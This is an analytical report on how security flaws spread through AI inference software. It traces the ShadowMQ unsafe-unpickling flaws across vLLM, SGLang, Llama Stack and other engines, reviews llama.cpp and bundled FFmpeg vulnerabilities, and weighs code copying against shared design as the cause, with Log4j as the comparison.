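Suppose that ten projects each have their own copy of the flawed code, and each has a 90% chance of fixing it within a year. If the projects act independently, the chance that all ten fix it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so at least one copy will probably still be flawed after a year. To raise the chance that all ten fix it to 90%, each project would need about a 99% chance of fixing its copy.

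The chain does well here partly because the example assumes that every team eventually updates. If each of the four teams had only a 90% chance of updating, the fix would reach the product 66% of the time. A missing update would also block everyone further down the chain, whereas a neglected copy affects only the users of the project that contains it. But 90% may be too high for the copies. He and colleagues found an upper repair rate of 84% with no one-year limit, and at that rate the chance that all ten copies are fixed falls to about 17%.

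A report of a flaw in one project prompts people to search others, so real projects do not act independently. Oligo Security began with Meta's Llama Stack and then scanned other inference frameworks for the same pattern. Dong and colleagues built a tool that starts from a published flaw and looks for variants in related projects.

Such searches tend to make repairs happen together. In an extreme case, one search would have a 90% chance of getting all ten copies fixed and a 10% chance of getting none fixed. The average number of flawed copies left would still be one, as in the independent case, but the chance of a complete repair would rise from 35% to 90%. Attackers can also learn from a public report what to look for, which increases the danger to any project the search missed.

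### Code and files that ship with a model

A further claim is that publishers rarely repair the code and files they ship with a model, however a flaw spreads. A Python file in a model's repository may call a flawed library, contain lines from another repository or repeat a common mistake. If the fault is in the file itself, someone has to edit the file, and users then have to load the new revision.

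Some indirect evidence supports this claim. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The average time between commits was 52.6 days but the median was 27 minutes, which suggests that publishers make many changes in short bursts. Some of these changes are automatic saves during training, so the commit counts may overstate maintenance. However, a repository that contains only weights may never need a security fix, and the study found continuing development among the 100 most popular models.

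A repair on the hub may also fail to reach people who already have the model. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a user's machine keeps downloaded models in a local cache, and that later loads can run the cached code without contacting the hub. They worry that malicious code could survive there, but an honest mistake could survive in the same way. If flawed files are rarely repaired in place, they are likely to remain in model repositories long after the related libraries have been fixed, and corrected code is likely to appear mainly in new models.

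## Were the unsafe messaging flaws copied or written anew?

ShadowMQ is the best-known case of one flaw appearing in several inference engines. Oligo Security, which found it, attributes it to developers copying code from one another. Good evidence of copying exists for some of the engines, but for others the published evidence shows only that they contain the same mistake.

### Six projects with the same flaw

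In 2024 Oligo's researchers examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages with recv_pyobj, a function in pyzmq, the library that gives Python programs access to ZeroMQ. The function's two-line body waits for a message, then unpickles whatever arrives. This is convenient for passing Python objects between processes, and nothing in the function's name suggests danger. But Llama Stack's socket was open to the network and accepted messages without checking who sent them, so a stranger could send a message that ran code on the server when unpickled.

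Meta responded quickly. It replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41, according to Cyber Florida, a cybersecurity centre. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) dates the public record of the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, to 23 October 2024.

In January, Oligo researcher Avi Lumelsky (2025) wrote in *CVE-2024-50050* that several AI frameworks used the pyzmq library unsafely. This was Oligo's first explanation, and it did not depend on copying. The post was the first in a planned series on misuse of the library.

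By November 2025 the company had found the same pattern in five more projects: vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server, and Sarathi-Serve, a research engine from Microsoft. It had also traced where some of the code came from, and now attributed the pattern to code reuse and, in some cases, direct copying and pasting.

The November report gives both explanations without clearly choosing between them. Its conclusion attributes the chain of flaws to "a single function in a single library" and, in the next sentence, to one project copying another's code. Both may be partly true, but they are different causes, since each team could have called the same risky function without copying any code.

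In vLLM, the flaw affects installations that split one model across several machines. The primary machine broadcasts messages, and the others connect to it and unpickle what they receive. According to OSV, an attacker who had already taken over the primary could use the flaw to take over the others. OSV lists every version from 0.5.2 until the fix in 0.10.0 as vulnerable. The advisory for this flaw, CVE-2025-30165, came out on 6 May 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025).

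vLLM's flaw may have more than one entry in the public databases. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53635 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) describes unsafe unpickling in version 0.6.2, in a part of vLLM called MessageQueue. That version is in the range OSV gives, and MessageQueue is in the same file as the flaw that OSV describes, so the two records probably concern the same code. One has a severity score of 8.0 and the other 9.8. Anyone who measured the spread of ShadowMQ by counting database entries could therefore count one mistake twice.

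TensorRT-LLM's flaw is CVE-2025-23254 and Modular's is CVE-2025-60455. Oligo Security recorded demonstrations of remote code execution on both. The Hacker News lists a severity score of 8.8 for the TensorRT-LLM flaw, while Oligo cites a critical rating of 9.3 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Nvidia and Modular fixed their software in different ways. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE number for the flaw when Oligo published its report.

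### Which projects copied

SGLang is the clearest case of copying because a comment at the top of its vulnerable file names vLLM as the source. The comment alone doesn't prove that the flaw was copied too, since SGLang's developers could have added the unsafe lines later. But Oligo Security compared the two projects' code and reports that SGLang copied the exact unpickling logic that made vLLM vulnerable.

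Oligo says that Modular's Max Server "borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang", but it quotes no code comment and shows no matching file. "Logic" could mean pasted lines, or a method that Modular's developers saw in someone else's code and wrote for themselves. Since part of SGLang's code came from vLLM, the borrowed logic may also have a single origin. The flaw was probably copied, because Oligo had examined the code and presents Modular as part of the same chain of copying, but the public evidence is weaker than for SGLang.

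There is no comparable published evidence of copying from Llama Stack. Oligo's report begins with Meta because its researchers first noticed the problem there, and some press accounts took this to mean that other projects had copied Meta's code. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw "the root cause". Shweta Sharma writes that the same insecure pattern appeared in other frameworks "from Meta", and that they all contained nearly identical code. Oligo wrote of "nearly identical unsafe patterns", which is a weaker claim. Its report doesn't name any project that copied from Llama Stack, and the one comment it quotes points to vLLM.

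The dates don't fit a Meta origin very well either. vLLM merged *add shm broadcast* (youkaichao, 2024), a change for broadcasting Python objects between processes, on 21 June 2024. Meta introduced Llama Stack in July, according to *Critical Security Flaw Discovered in Meta's AI Framework*, but the gap is too small to be conclusive. The June change sent objects through memory shared by processes on one machine, and OSV lists 0.5.2 as the earliest version with the network flaw, so the dangerous part of the file could be newer than the file itself. Meta's developers had presumably also been writing Llama Stack for some time before they released it.

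The two pieces of code work differently, which is a better reason to doubt a link. Llama Stack exposed a socket and called recv_pyobj on whatever came in. In vLLM, the vulnerable machine makes the connection, and MessageQueue passes the message directly to pickle's loading function instead of calling recv_pyobj. Someone adapting Meta's code for vLLM would have had to change both of these things while keeping the mistake. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the two teams independently used pickle, Python's built-in tool for serializing objects, to send Python objects over ZeroMQ.

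No one has publicly traced the flaw in TensorRT-LLM to another project. Oligo includes it among the engines with nearly identical patterns, but doesn't say which project Nvidia's developers might have copied from. The report's remark that the same flaw can end up in frameworks "from Meta to NVIDIA" follows a discussion of poor documentation and coding assistants, which can lead developers to the same mistake without any copying.

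It is harder to tell whether the flaw in Sarathi-Serve was copied or written anew. Oligo reports that Sarathi-Serve is vulnerable and that Microsoft has not fixed it, but doesn't discuss where the code came from.

### How much a resemblance proves

The unsafe pattern is very short. A program that accepts Python objects over ZeroMQ needs one instruction to receive a message and another to unpickle it, and there are only a few ways to write them. Two programmers working independently could easily produce the same two lines. The nearly identical patterns Oligo found in five engines therefore show that the engines have the same flaw, but they are little evidence of how it got there.

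Names and file layouts are better evidence of copying, because programmers have far more freedom in choosing them. If two projects share several unusual names for the same things in one file, coincidence is hard to believe.

All of these engines use ZeroMQ, and pyzmq's recv_pyobj function is easy to misuse, but pyzmq was not the source of the flaws in the way Log4j was for Log4Shell. Log4j's maintainers could remove the dangerous feature from Log4j, whereas here the danger came from how each engine used a function that worked as intended. The Hacker News reports that pyzmq has "addressed" the issue, but this may not mean that installing a newer version fixes it. Cyber Florida describes a clear warning in pyzmq's documentation to use recv_pyobj only with trusted sources. That warning may prevent future mistakes, but it doesn't fix a program that already calls the function, or one like vLLM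 that receives the bytes and unpickles them itself.

### AITER and KTransformers

Researchers kept finding the pattern in 2026, including in AITER, AMD's library of fast operations for engines running on its GPUs. AITER versions 0.1.14 and earlier receive messages over ZeroMQ and unpickle them without authentication. VulnCheck's *AI Tensor Engine for ROCm (AITER) 0.1.14 Unauthenticated RCE* credits Yu Sun with finding the flaw, CVE-2026-49121.

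AITER's flawed file has the same name as vLLM's, shm_broadcast.py. It passes messages through a class named MessageQueue and stores the address for remote connections in a field named remote_subscribe_addr. Both names also appear in *shm_broadcast*, vLLM's documentation for its own file. vLLM keeps that file in a folder called device_communicators, and vLLM's *aiter_custom_all_reduce* shows that AITER has a folder with the same name.

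MessageQueue is an obvious name for a queue of messages, so that match alone wouldn't be evidence of copying. The four matches together are hard to explain unless one project's developers had the other's code in front of them. AMD's developers might have taken the file directly from vLLM or from another project that had already adapted it, as SGLang's developers adapted code from vLLM. But AMD builds AITER partly for use inside vLLM, so its developers may have matched vLLM's names to make the two fit together and written the contents themselves. Because of that possibility, AITER is best described as a probable copy.

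If AITER's code was copied from vLLM, it has come back to vLLM's users through Red Hat's packages. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-49121*, the company's vLLM packages for AMD hardware include AITER as a dependency, in versions 0.1.5 to 0.1.10.post2, all of them vulnerable. A customer could run a version of vLLM with the original flaw fixed and still receive a very similar one in AITER, which they would miss if they checked only vLLM's own advisories.

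The risk in practice depends on the network. Red Hat gives the flaw a lower score (8.1) than VulnCheck (9.2) or the National Vulnerability Database (9.8, as listed by Red Hat) because an attacker needs access to the cluster's internal network or some control over the address a worker connects to. Red Hat says this is not a default attack on an internet-facing service.

The second case is in KTransformers, another inference engine. The flaw is in its scheduler, which manages the order of work. In one optional mode, the scheduler opened a ZeroMQ socket on all of the machine's network addresses and unpickled what arrived without checking the sender, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754 · Kvcache Ai · Transformers* (2026). The entry, dated 23 April 2026, credits Valentin Lobstein and gives the flaw, CVE-2026-26210, a score of 9.8. The flaw affects versions before 0.5.4.

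KTransformers and vLLM had the same flaw in different designs. vLLM's socket receives a one-way broadcast from the primary machine, while KTransformers used a type of socket that accepts messages from many clients and can reply to each. The KTransformers advisory mentions none of the names that connect AITER to vLLM and doesn't give the code's origin. The KTransformers developers may have borrowed the code from an unidentified project, but there is no known link.

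The Positive Technologies entry also gets the product's name wrong. Its title and its list of affected products give the name as "Transformers", without the K, which is the name of Hugging Face's much more widely used and unrelated library. A person reading the description would see the difference, but an automated tool that matched product names might warn users of the Hugging Face library instead of those affected by the flaw.

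| Project | CVE | Evidence of a link to another project's code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | SGLang's file names it as the source | Origin of at least one copy |
| SGLang | None when Oligo reported the flaw | Comment in the vulnerable file | Documented copy |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Oligo's statement that it borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | Probable copy |
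| AITER | CVE-2026-49121 | File, class, field and folder names that match vLLM's | Probable copy |
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | None, and its code works differently from vLLM's | No known link |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | None beyond the unsafe pattern | No known link |
| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | None, and it uses a different type of socket from vLLM | No known link |
| Sarathi-Serve | None when Oligo reported the flaw | Oligo does not discuss its origin | Undetermined |

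"No known link" is a weak verdict, since developers so rarely record where they copied code from.

### Recurring flaws beyond messaging

ShadowMQ is one pattern in one kind of software. Dong and colleagues studied a wider range of AI infrastructure to see whether the same flaws kept appearing in projects that do similar jobs.

The 688 repositories came mainly from a GitHub search for projects created since the start of 2023, plus older ones that had turned up in vulnerability reports. More than half (373) coordinate AI agents, 149 serve models or run inference, and only 21 are mainly for training. The field is growing quickly, with 124 of the projects created in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. Many teams are therefore writing the same kinds of program at the same time, often in Python.

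The researchers gathered public records of flaws from January 2024 onwards and left out those about other kinds of software. The remaining 597 records covered 251 flaws in 18 projects, because several records could describe the same flaw. For 232 of the flaws, the public record explained how an attacker would trigger them. The researchers grouped these 232 by the job the code was doing and the type of mistake.

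Several groups included flaws from more than one project. One group contained 16 flaws in four projects that let an outsider exhaust the resources of a program serving models. Another 13, also in four projects, let users bypass access controls. Eleven flaws in seven projects let an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chose. The group most like ShadowMQ contained nine flaws in five projects, where a model loader deserialised untrusted files.

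This establishes that similar mistakes recur, but gives less evidence of why. Almost any program that answers requests over a network can run out of resources, so the largest group might look much the same in software unrelated to AI. The groups also don't separate copied flaws from independent ones. Some of the nine model-loading flaws could come from the same original code, but Dong and colleagues did not trace the files' history to find out.

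### How similar are the projects?

The argument for shared design depends on the projects resembling each other in ways that affect security. Dong and colleagues tested this most closely, using seven popular model-training frameworks, including LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift.

The researchers used two measures. First, they used a language model to turn each project's README, the introductory page on GitHub, into a list of numbers, and calculated how close the lists were for each pair of projects. The median score was 0.88, and LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift scored 0.92. Second, they checked file and folder names for signs of 12 features, such as tests or a web interface. Six of the seven frameworks appeared to have code for working with vLLM, and six appeared to have code for resuming interrupted training.

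Both measures are indirect. Two READMEs can sound alike because training frameworks all advertise the same abilities in the same words. The scores also run high in general. In a separate comparison based on project descriptions, llama_index, which connects language models to documents, scored 0.60 against IsaacLab, which simulates robots. A folder with "vllm" in its name shows that a project works with vLLM but not whether it does so safely. The researchers say that the file measure is "not proof of identical behavior".

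Their leading example is more persuasive because they followed the code. The LLaMA-Factory flaw (CVE-2025-53002) and its variant in ms-swift both lead from a web page to torch.load, PyTorch's loading function. The routes differ so much that nobody is likely to have copied the whole path, but both end in a call to a convenient function in a shared library, as the Llama Stack flaw did with recv_pyobj. The similarity may come only from two teams using the same function for a similar job.

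Variants can also appear inside one project. Dong and colleagues report more than 17 in llama_index, each in a module that connects to a different kind of database. In two of these, the code for deleting a document inserts an identifier from outside directly into a database command. This looks like a shared habit, since the databases and commands differ, but a developer adding support for a new database may well start from the module for an old one. Even within a single repository, the finished code doesn't always show whether a flaw was copied or written anew.

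### Searching for variants

Dong and colleagues built a tool called InfraScope to look for variants. It uses language models to search a project and then checks its findings. To test it, they gave it eight published flaws and 20 projects to search.

InfraScope reported 31 possible variants, and manual review found that 24 were real. The researchers gave two other tools the same task.

| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Real flaws missed |
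|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 |
| Claude Code, a general programming agent | 25 | 39 | 44 |
| Vulnhalla, which combines a conventional code scanner with a language model | 10 | 16 | 59 |

Together the three tools found 69 real flaws, of which InfraScope found about 35%. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers counted a flaw as missed only if another tool had found it, and all three may have overlooked others. Such a search can give maintainers a good list of flaws to fix, but a project may still be unsafe even if the search finds none.

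The researchers linked 12 of InfraScope's finds, in BentoML, Megatron-Bridge and ms-swift, to the LLaMA-Factory flaw, more than to any other, although they sometimes linked one find to more than one published flaw. Including a separate study of the agent program OpenClaw, they report more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of these by publication, and four had CVE numbers. These acknowledgements are better support than the manual labels alone, because a maintainer has less reason than a tool's inventor to call something a real flaw.

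Most of the seven false alarms depended on whom a program is supposed to trust. InfraScope flagged one tool for running code that its user had typed in, which was the tool's purpose. It also flagged how BentoML handles a reply from an internal service, but an attacker would first have needed control of that service. vLLM's messaging flaw is a similar case. Its advisory treats the flaw as real even though an attacker needs access inside the cluster, and another reviewer might have called it a network problem. Counts of variants therefore depend partly on whom reviewers think a program should trust.

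The choice of test cases also favoured finding variants. The researchers picked published flaws from projects that had similar counterparts, then searched the projects that looked most alike. This is sensible for testing a tool, but the 24 finds can't be used to estimate how common variants are across all 688 repositories. None of the eight starting flaws involved messages between an engine's processes, so the experiment doesn't directly test what happened with ShadowMQ.

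### Weighing copying against shared design

Among the ShadowMQ flaws, copying is the better explanation for the one in SGLang, and probably for those in Modular and AITER. Separate mistakes with a common tool seem more likely for Llama Stack and KTransformers, because their code differs in ways that someone copying would have had little reason to introduce. The flaw in TensorRT-LLM could have arisen either way.

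The two causes also work together, because someone has to write a flaw before others can copy it. As far as anyone has shown, vLLM's developers made their own mistake, and at least one other project then copied it. A convenient but unsafe function makes such mistakes more common, and an admired engine gives other developers a reason to copy its code, including any mistakes in it.

File histories could settle some of the remaining doubts. An investigator could compare the first version of TensorRT-LLM's vulnerable code with what vLLM and the other engines had published by that date. A long match in names, comments and structure would suggest copying. Without one, an independent mistake would be more likely, though not certain. Oligo Security says it traced the code's lineage, but it published the result for only two of the projects.

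The answer affects how maintainers should look for the next case. A search for files that resemble vLLM's would probably have led to AITER long before 2026 but would have missed KTransformers. A search for any program that unpickles messages from a socket could have found both. It would also flag many harmless programs whose processes exchange pickles on a single machine, and someone would have to check each by hand.

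## Do embedded engines and libraries carry flaws as Log4j did?

Each engine affected by ShadowMQ had its own unsafe code. The closest equivalents to Log4j in AI software are products that embed all of llama.cpp, and Python packages that bundle compiled libraries.

### Products that contain llama.cpp

Many products add a friendlier interface to llama.cpp. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) name four desktop programs that build on it: Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All. They also mention "hundreds of smaller projects", without explaining how they got that number. Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, presented ten flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026.

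llama.cpp is less hidden than Log4j was. Anyone who builds a program for running models has to choose an engine, and Ollama lists its llama.cpp updates in its release notes. Log4j mostly reached packages through a chain of other libraries. Some products do get llama.cpp indirectly, however. Tokarev and Itach describe toolkits that let developers add a local model to an Android app with a few lines of code, and a developer who uses one may not know which engine is inside.

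A fix in llama.cpp reaches a product's users only when the product's developers release a new version. The same is true of llama-cpp-python, a package for calling llama.cpp from Python. In March 2024, after a researcher found flaws in the code that reads model files, Willison advised people with old installations of llama.cpp or llama-cpp-python to upgrade in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*.

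Keeping up with llama.cpp is hard because it changes so fast. Its build number rose from b9445 on 1 June 2026 to b12658 on 24 November, an average of about 18 builds a day. No downstream team could test and ship every build, so the copy inside a product is nearly always out of date. This isn't necessarily dangerous, since new builds add mistakes as well as remove them.

### The ten flaws from DEF CON

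llama.cpp's developers write it in C and C++, languages in which programmers reserve and release memory by hand. If one part of a program releases a block of memory while another part is still using it, the program may crash. In the worst case, an attacker can control what ends up in that memory and run their own code. Python and Java mostly manage memory automatically, so their programmers rarely have to worry about this kind of mistake.

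The two flaws that Tokarev and Itach rate as most serious are in the server program that comes with llama.cpp. An operator can set the server to unload a model that nobody is using, which frees GPU memory for other work. But if a request arrives at the wrong moment, the server may keep using memory it has just released. Both flaws score 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. In tests, Tokarev and Itach gained some control over what the server read but did not manage to run code. A server is at risk from a remote attacker only if its operator has switched on unloading.

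They did run code through a flaw in sample code for Android apps, which llama.cpp's developers had published to show how an app can use the library. According to Tokarev and Itach, dozens of projects copied this sample. Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, a companion article for non-specialists, says that most offline AI apps copied it. The technical report names five Android apps that run models through llama.cpp but doesn't show which of them contain the sample, so the broader claim lacks published support.

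llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, and Tokarev and Itach consider the new version only partly fixed. In any case, an app developer who installs the newest llama.cpp library may still have the old sample code in the app. The flaw therefore spread by copying, even though the apps also embed the library.

Other flaws are in the library itself, including one in a function that reserves memory for a batch of input and two in functions that restore a saved session. Flaws like these could affect any product that contains llama.cpp, but only if the product uses the faulty function on data that an attacker can influence. For one of the session flaws, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* finds that an attacker would first need permission to write files in the server's session folder. Even then, the damage would be limited to a small leak of memory contents and perhaps a crash.

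### When upstream has no fix

Tokarev and Itach first reported a flaw to llama.cpp's maintainers in July 2025. By their account, the maintainers closed several of their reports without a fix, and MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, assigned no CVE numbers despite months of requests. VulnCheck reserved the numbers in May 2026. On 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still in the latest build, including the two in the server. Tokarev and Itach then published their own patches for these five.

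This is the researchers' account, and at least one of the closures had an obvious reason. The researchers submitted their reports on the Android sample in January 2026, three weeks after llama.cpp's developers had replaced the sample, and the maintainers closed the reports the same day.

Still, the delay weakens the comparison with Log4j. Apache had a first fix ready about two weeks after it learned of Log4Shell, and the hard part was getting that fix to everyone. For the five unfixed flaws, llama.cpp's maintainers had no fix to distribute. A downstream team that wanted one had to write it or take it from Cyera, then make sure it still worked after each move to a newer build. Until May, there was also no CVE number for scanners to match against anyone's copy.

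### Was Ollama affected in November?

The upstream fix went more smoothly for a more recent flaw, CVE-2026-137567, in llama.cpp's RPC server. This optional program lets several machines share the work of running one model. Anyone who can connect to a vulnerable server can crash it and may be able to run code on it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that llama.cpp's developers released the fix on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Nobody had reported an attack by 27 November.

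The flaw is new as well as optional. It first appeared in build b11450, only about two months before the fix, judging by the average pace of builds since June. A product that still contained a copy from August would not have had it. Log4Shell affected every version since 2013, so a product was unlikely to avoid it by being slow to update.

On 10 November, Ollama's developers moved to llama.cpp build b12257, which is within the affected range. This doesn't make Ollama vulnerable, because the flaw matters only on machines that run the RPC server, and llama.cpp can be used without it.

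A second flaw that Faisal describes, CVE-2026-137057, could matter more to Ollama. It lets a client hang llama.cpp's main server and use up its memory. Ollama has started that server as a separate process since version 0.30, and build b12257 is also in the affected range for this flaw. Whether someone could trigger it through Ollama depends on which parts of a request Ollama passes on to the server.

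The table lists the flaws for which the affected part and the conditions are clearest.

| Flaw | Part of llama.cpp | Affected builds | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android memory flaw | Sample code for apps | b1886 to b7445, with a partial fix afterwards | Users of apps that contain the sample |
| CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Main server | From b7492, with no fix by 1 June 2026 | Operators who let the server unload idle models |
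| CVE-2026-137057 | Main server | From b7118 until the fix in b12604 | Operators whose server accepts requests from people they don't trust |
| CVE-2026-137567 | RPC server | b11450 to b12657 | Operators who run the RPC server |

An Ollama user who knew which llama.cpp build they had would still need to find out whether Ollama uses the faulty part. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the CVE entry, which lists llama.cpp as the only affected product, so a search for Ollama wouldn't find it. The entry gives a severity score of 9.3, while Faisal gives 9.8.

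These sources don't establish which well-known desktop programs were vulnerable. Tokarev and Itach quote no response from the makers of Ollama, LM Studio, Jan or GPT4All, and Faisal names no downstream product. A shared engine is a good reason to ask each maker whether its product is affected, but it doesn't prove that the product has the flaw.

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, has been more open about its copies of llama.cpp. Its *CVE-2026-86317* page describes another RPC server flaw, which lets a remote client stop the program. The page lists the llama.cpp packages in Debian's testing and unstable releases as vulnerable and gives their version numbers. It also notes that llama.cpp's issue tracker automatically closed the original report because nobody had responded to it. If every product that embeds llama.cpp had a page like this, users could check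 their own risk in minutes.

Serious flaws keep appearing in the RPC server. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier one that allowed remote code execution until build b8492, and Faisal reports that the November flaw was the third critical one in about five weeks. llama.cpp's documentation already called the RPC feature "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network. A downstream team that leaves out the RPC feature avoids these flaws without having to track them.

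### A video decoder inside vLLM

Python packages often contain code in other languages, such as C or C++, because Python is slow at heavy calculation. The developer compiles this code in advance and puts the result in the package, together with any libraries it needs. Someone who installs the package gets all of this, but the package manager shows only the package's name and version.

vLLM's CVE-2026-22778, which became public in February 2026, involves exactly this kind of bundling. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces vLLM's own advisory, describes how a stranger could send vLLM the address of a malicious video and run code on the server. Part of the fault was in vLLM. Its error messages could reveal where data was stored in memory, which made an attack much easier. But the flaw that let an attacker take control was in a video decoder several layers down.

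vLLM uses OpenCV, a library for working with images and video, to open video files. It gets OpenCV from a Python package called opencv-python-headless. That package includes a copy of FFmpeg, a large collection of free software for audio and video, and FFmpeg uses a decoder for the JPEG2000 image format, where the flaw was. A team could run vLLM for years without learning that it contained any of this. A code change that a contributor proposed on GitHub (2026) in April would have made OpenCV an optional part of vLLM, which means that until then people received it whether or not they used video.

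The flaw probably became public about five months before vLLM's advisory. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), dated 9 September 2025, describes the same kind of memory error in the same feature of FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder, in all versions before 8.0. vLLM's advisory doesn't cite that number, so the match is an inference from the two descriptions. If it is right, a security team that searched for vLLM during those months would not have found this flaw.

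The advisory lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but attackers could exploit the flaw only in installations that served a model that accepts video. Many companies use vLLM only for text, so they had the faulty decoder on their machines but didn't use it.

### Repairing the layers

vLLM's developers could correct the error messages themselves, but for the decoder they depended on OpenCV's packagers. Miggo's *CVE-2026-22778* reports that vLLM's fix moved to a release of opencv-python-headless with a repaired FFmpeg.

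An issue on GitHub shows how this kind of repair can go wrong. The person who filed it unpacked release 4.13.0.92 of the OpenCV package and found FFmpeg 5.1 inside, even though the packagers' build instructions specified 8.0.1. They guessed that the packagers' build system had used an old stored image. A scan of the files found 14 known flaws in the old FFmpeg. Reading the build instructions therefore isn't enough to tell what a package contains. The issue doesn't prove that vLLM's repair failed, because vLLM may have used another release and developers sometimes add security fixes to old versions of FFmpeg.

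A tool that checks only package names would have missed the problem. DepScope's *opencv-python-headless*, an entry from one such service, lists no known vulnerabilities for the same release. The service would find the old FFmpeg only if someone published an advisory against the OpenCV package itself. GitLab's *GHSA-jh2j-j4j9-crg3* (2024) is an advisory of this kind, covering older releases of opencv-python-headless that included a vulnerable copy of libwebp, an image library. It dates from August 2024, but the libwebp flaw has a 2023 CVE number.

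Updating the computer's operating system doesn't help either, because the Python package uses its own bundled copy of FFmpeg. Ubuntu, another version of Linux, maintains separate FFmpeg packages. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for release 24.04, but its developers decided against one for 22.04 because adapting it to the older code would have been too intrusive. Installing Ubuntu's fix on a 24.04 server would not change the copy inside OpenCV.

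Red Hat built its own version of OpenCV with FFmpeg after vLLM's developers switched to OpenCV for video, according to Red Hat's *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*. Its customers may therefore have a different FFmpeg from someone who installed the same version of vLLM from the usual Python source. Unstructured's developers, who make a tool for processing documents, instead replaced the standard OpenCV packages with one that has no FFmpeg, according to *feat*, the note on their code change. The change removed all 14 flaws and would suit any project that needs OpenCV only for still images.

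### Old dependencies in model repositories

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code that accompanies 52 open language models on GitHub. Of these repositories, 33 had a file listing the packages they needed, and 25 of the 33 (75.8%) allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. The most common vulnerable package was Hugging Face's Transformers library. Of the 22 repositories that specified which versions of Transformers they accepted, 18 allowed a vulnerable one.

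To reach the figure of 75.8%, Liu and colleagues counted a file that accepted a range of versions as vulnerable if any version in the range had a flaw. A file that asks for version 4.0 or later would count, even though a new installation would normally fetch the latest version, with the flaw already fixed. By this measure, ranges looked worse than exact versions, at 28.5% against 19.8%, but in the Maven simulation, ranges of compatible versions helped fixes to spread. The exact versions are more worrying, because anyone who follows the instructions for StarCoder, a code-writing model, will install the same old release of Transformers each time.

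The sample is also old, with the average repository dating from 2021. Many of the models come from academic papers whose authors had little reason to maintain the code after publication. People who use these models today may well run them in vLLM or llama.cpp without installing the packages on the original list. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a project can list a vulnerable package without using the faulty part.

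Only nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%) had accepted a change that dealt with a vulnerability. The researchers searched for changes using words such as "security" and "CVE", then checked the results by hand. They would have missed routine updates that happened to remove a flaw, so the true share could be higher. The nine were mostly popular projects, and the number of such changes correlated closely with a repository's GitHub stars.

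The projects that did act were often quick. Half of the 79 changes that updated a package came within 11 days of the release of a clean version, though the slowest took 502 days. Like the update times for Log4j, these figures leave out projects that never updated.

Liu and colleagues checked the packages that each repository named in its own files, so they did not count hidden components, such as libraries that those packages brought with them or compiled code like the FFmpeg inside OpenCV. A free scanner could have flagged the outdated packages they did find, but it seems that nobody was checking in most of these repositories.

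### How much of the Log4j pattern carries over

vLLM's video flaw fits the hidden-component account closely. The faulty code was several layers down, the package list didn't show it, and the repair depended on several separate teams. The faulty part wasn't AI software at all, but a general-purpose decoder that had come along with an image library. opencv-python-headless has about 10.7 million downloads a week, according to DepScope, so most of the people who received its copy of FFmpeg probably had nothing to do with vLLM. A company looking for the next Log4j in its AI systems should therefore check the ordinary libraries as carefully as the engines.

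llama.cpp fits less well. Its downstream developers generally know that they use it, and an inventory that listed it would still leave them to work out whether their product uses the part with the flaw. Nearly every program writes logs, but few llama.cpp users split a model across several machines.

The flaws in reading model files that Willison wrote about in 2024 were closer to Log4Shell in this respect, since every product that uses llama.cpp has to open a model file. Developers patched them six days after the researcher reported them. An attacker would still have had to persuade someone to load a doctored model, whereas typing a line of text into a login page could be enough to exploit Log4Shell. But people download models from strangers every day, and a similar flaw found now would affect far more products than the 2024 flaws did.

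## Does a fix reach every copy?

Apache needed several releases to repair Log4j, but every downstream project could install each of them. Each project with a ShadowMQ flaw needed its own fix, and its maintainers first had to learn that they needed one.

### How the six projects responded

All six projects unpickled messages without checking who had sent them. Their developers could replace pickle with a format that can't carry instructions, or keep pickle and block strangers' messages before they reach it.

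Meta removed the cause of the flaw from Llama Stack in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON. According to Oligo Security, Modular did the same in June 2025 by switching to msgpack, a compact binary format for simple data. Someone who can reach either program may still be able to send it false data, but can no longer choose what code runs when the program reads it.

Nvidia kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM and added an HMAC check in May 2025. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code for each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. According to an SGLang maintainer who had looked at Nvidia's code and described it in March 2026, the server creates the key when it starts and gives it to the other participating machines. The check should keep out a stranger on the network, but an attacker who had taken over one of the machines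 could read the key and sign a malicious pickle that the others would accept.

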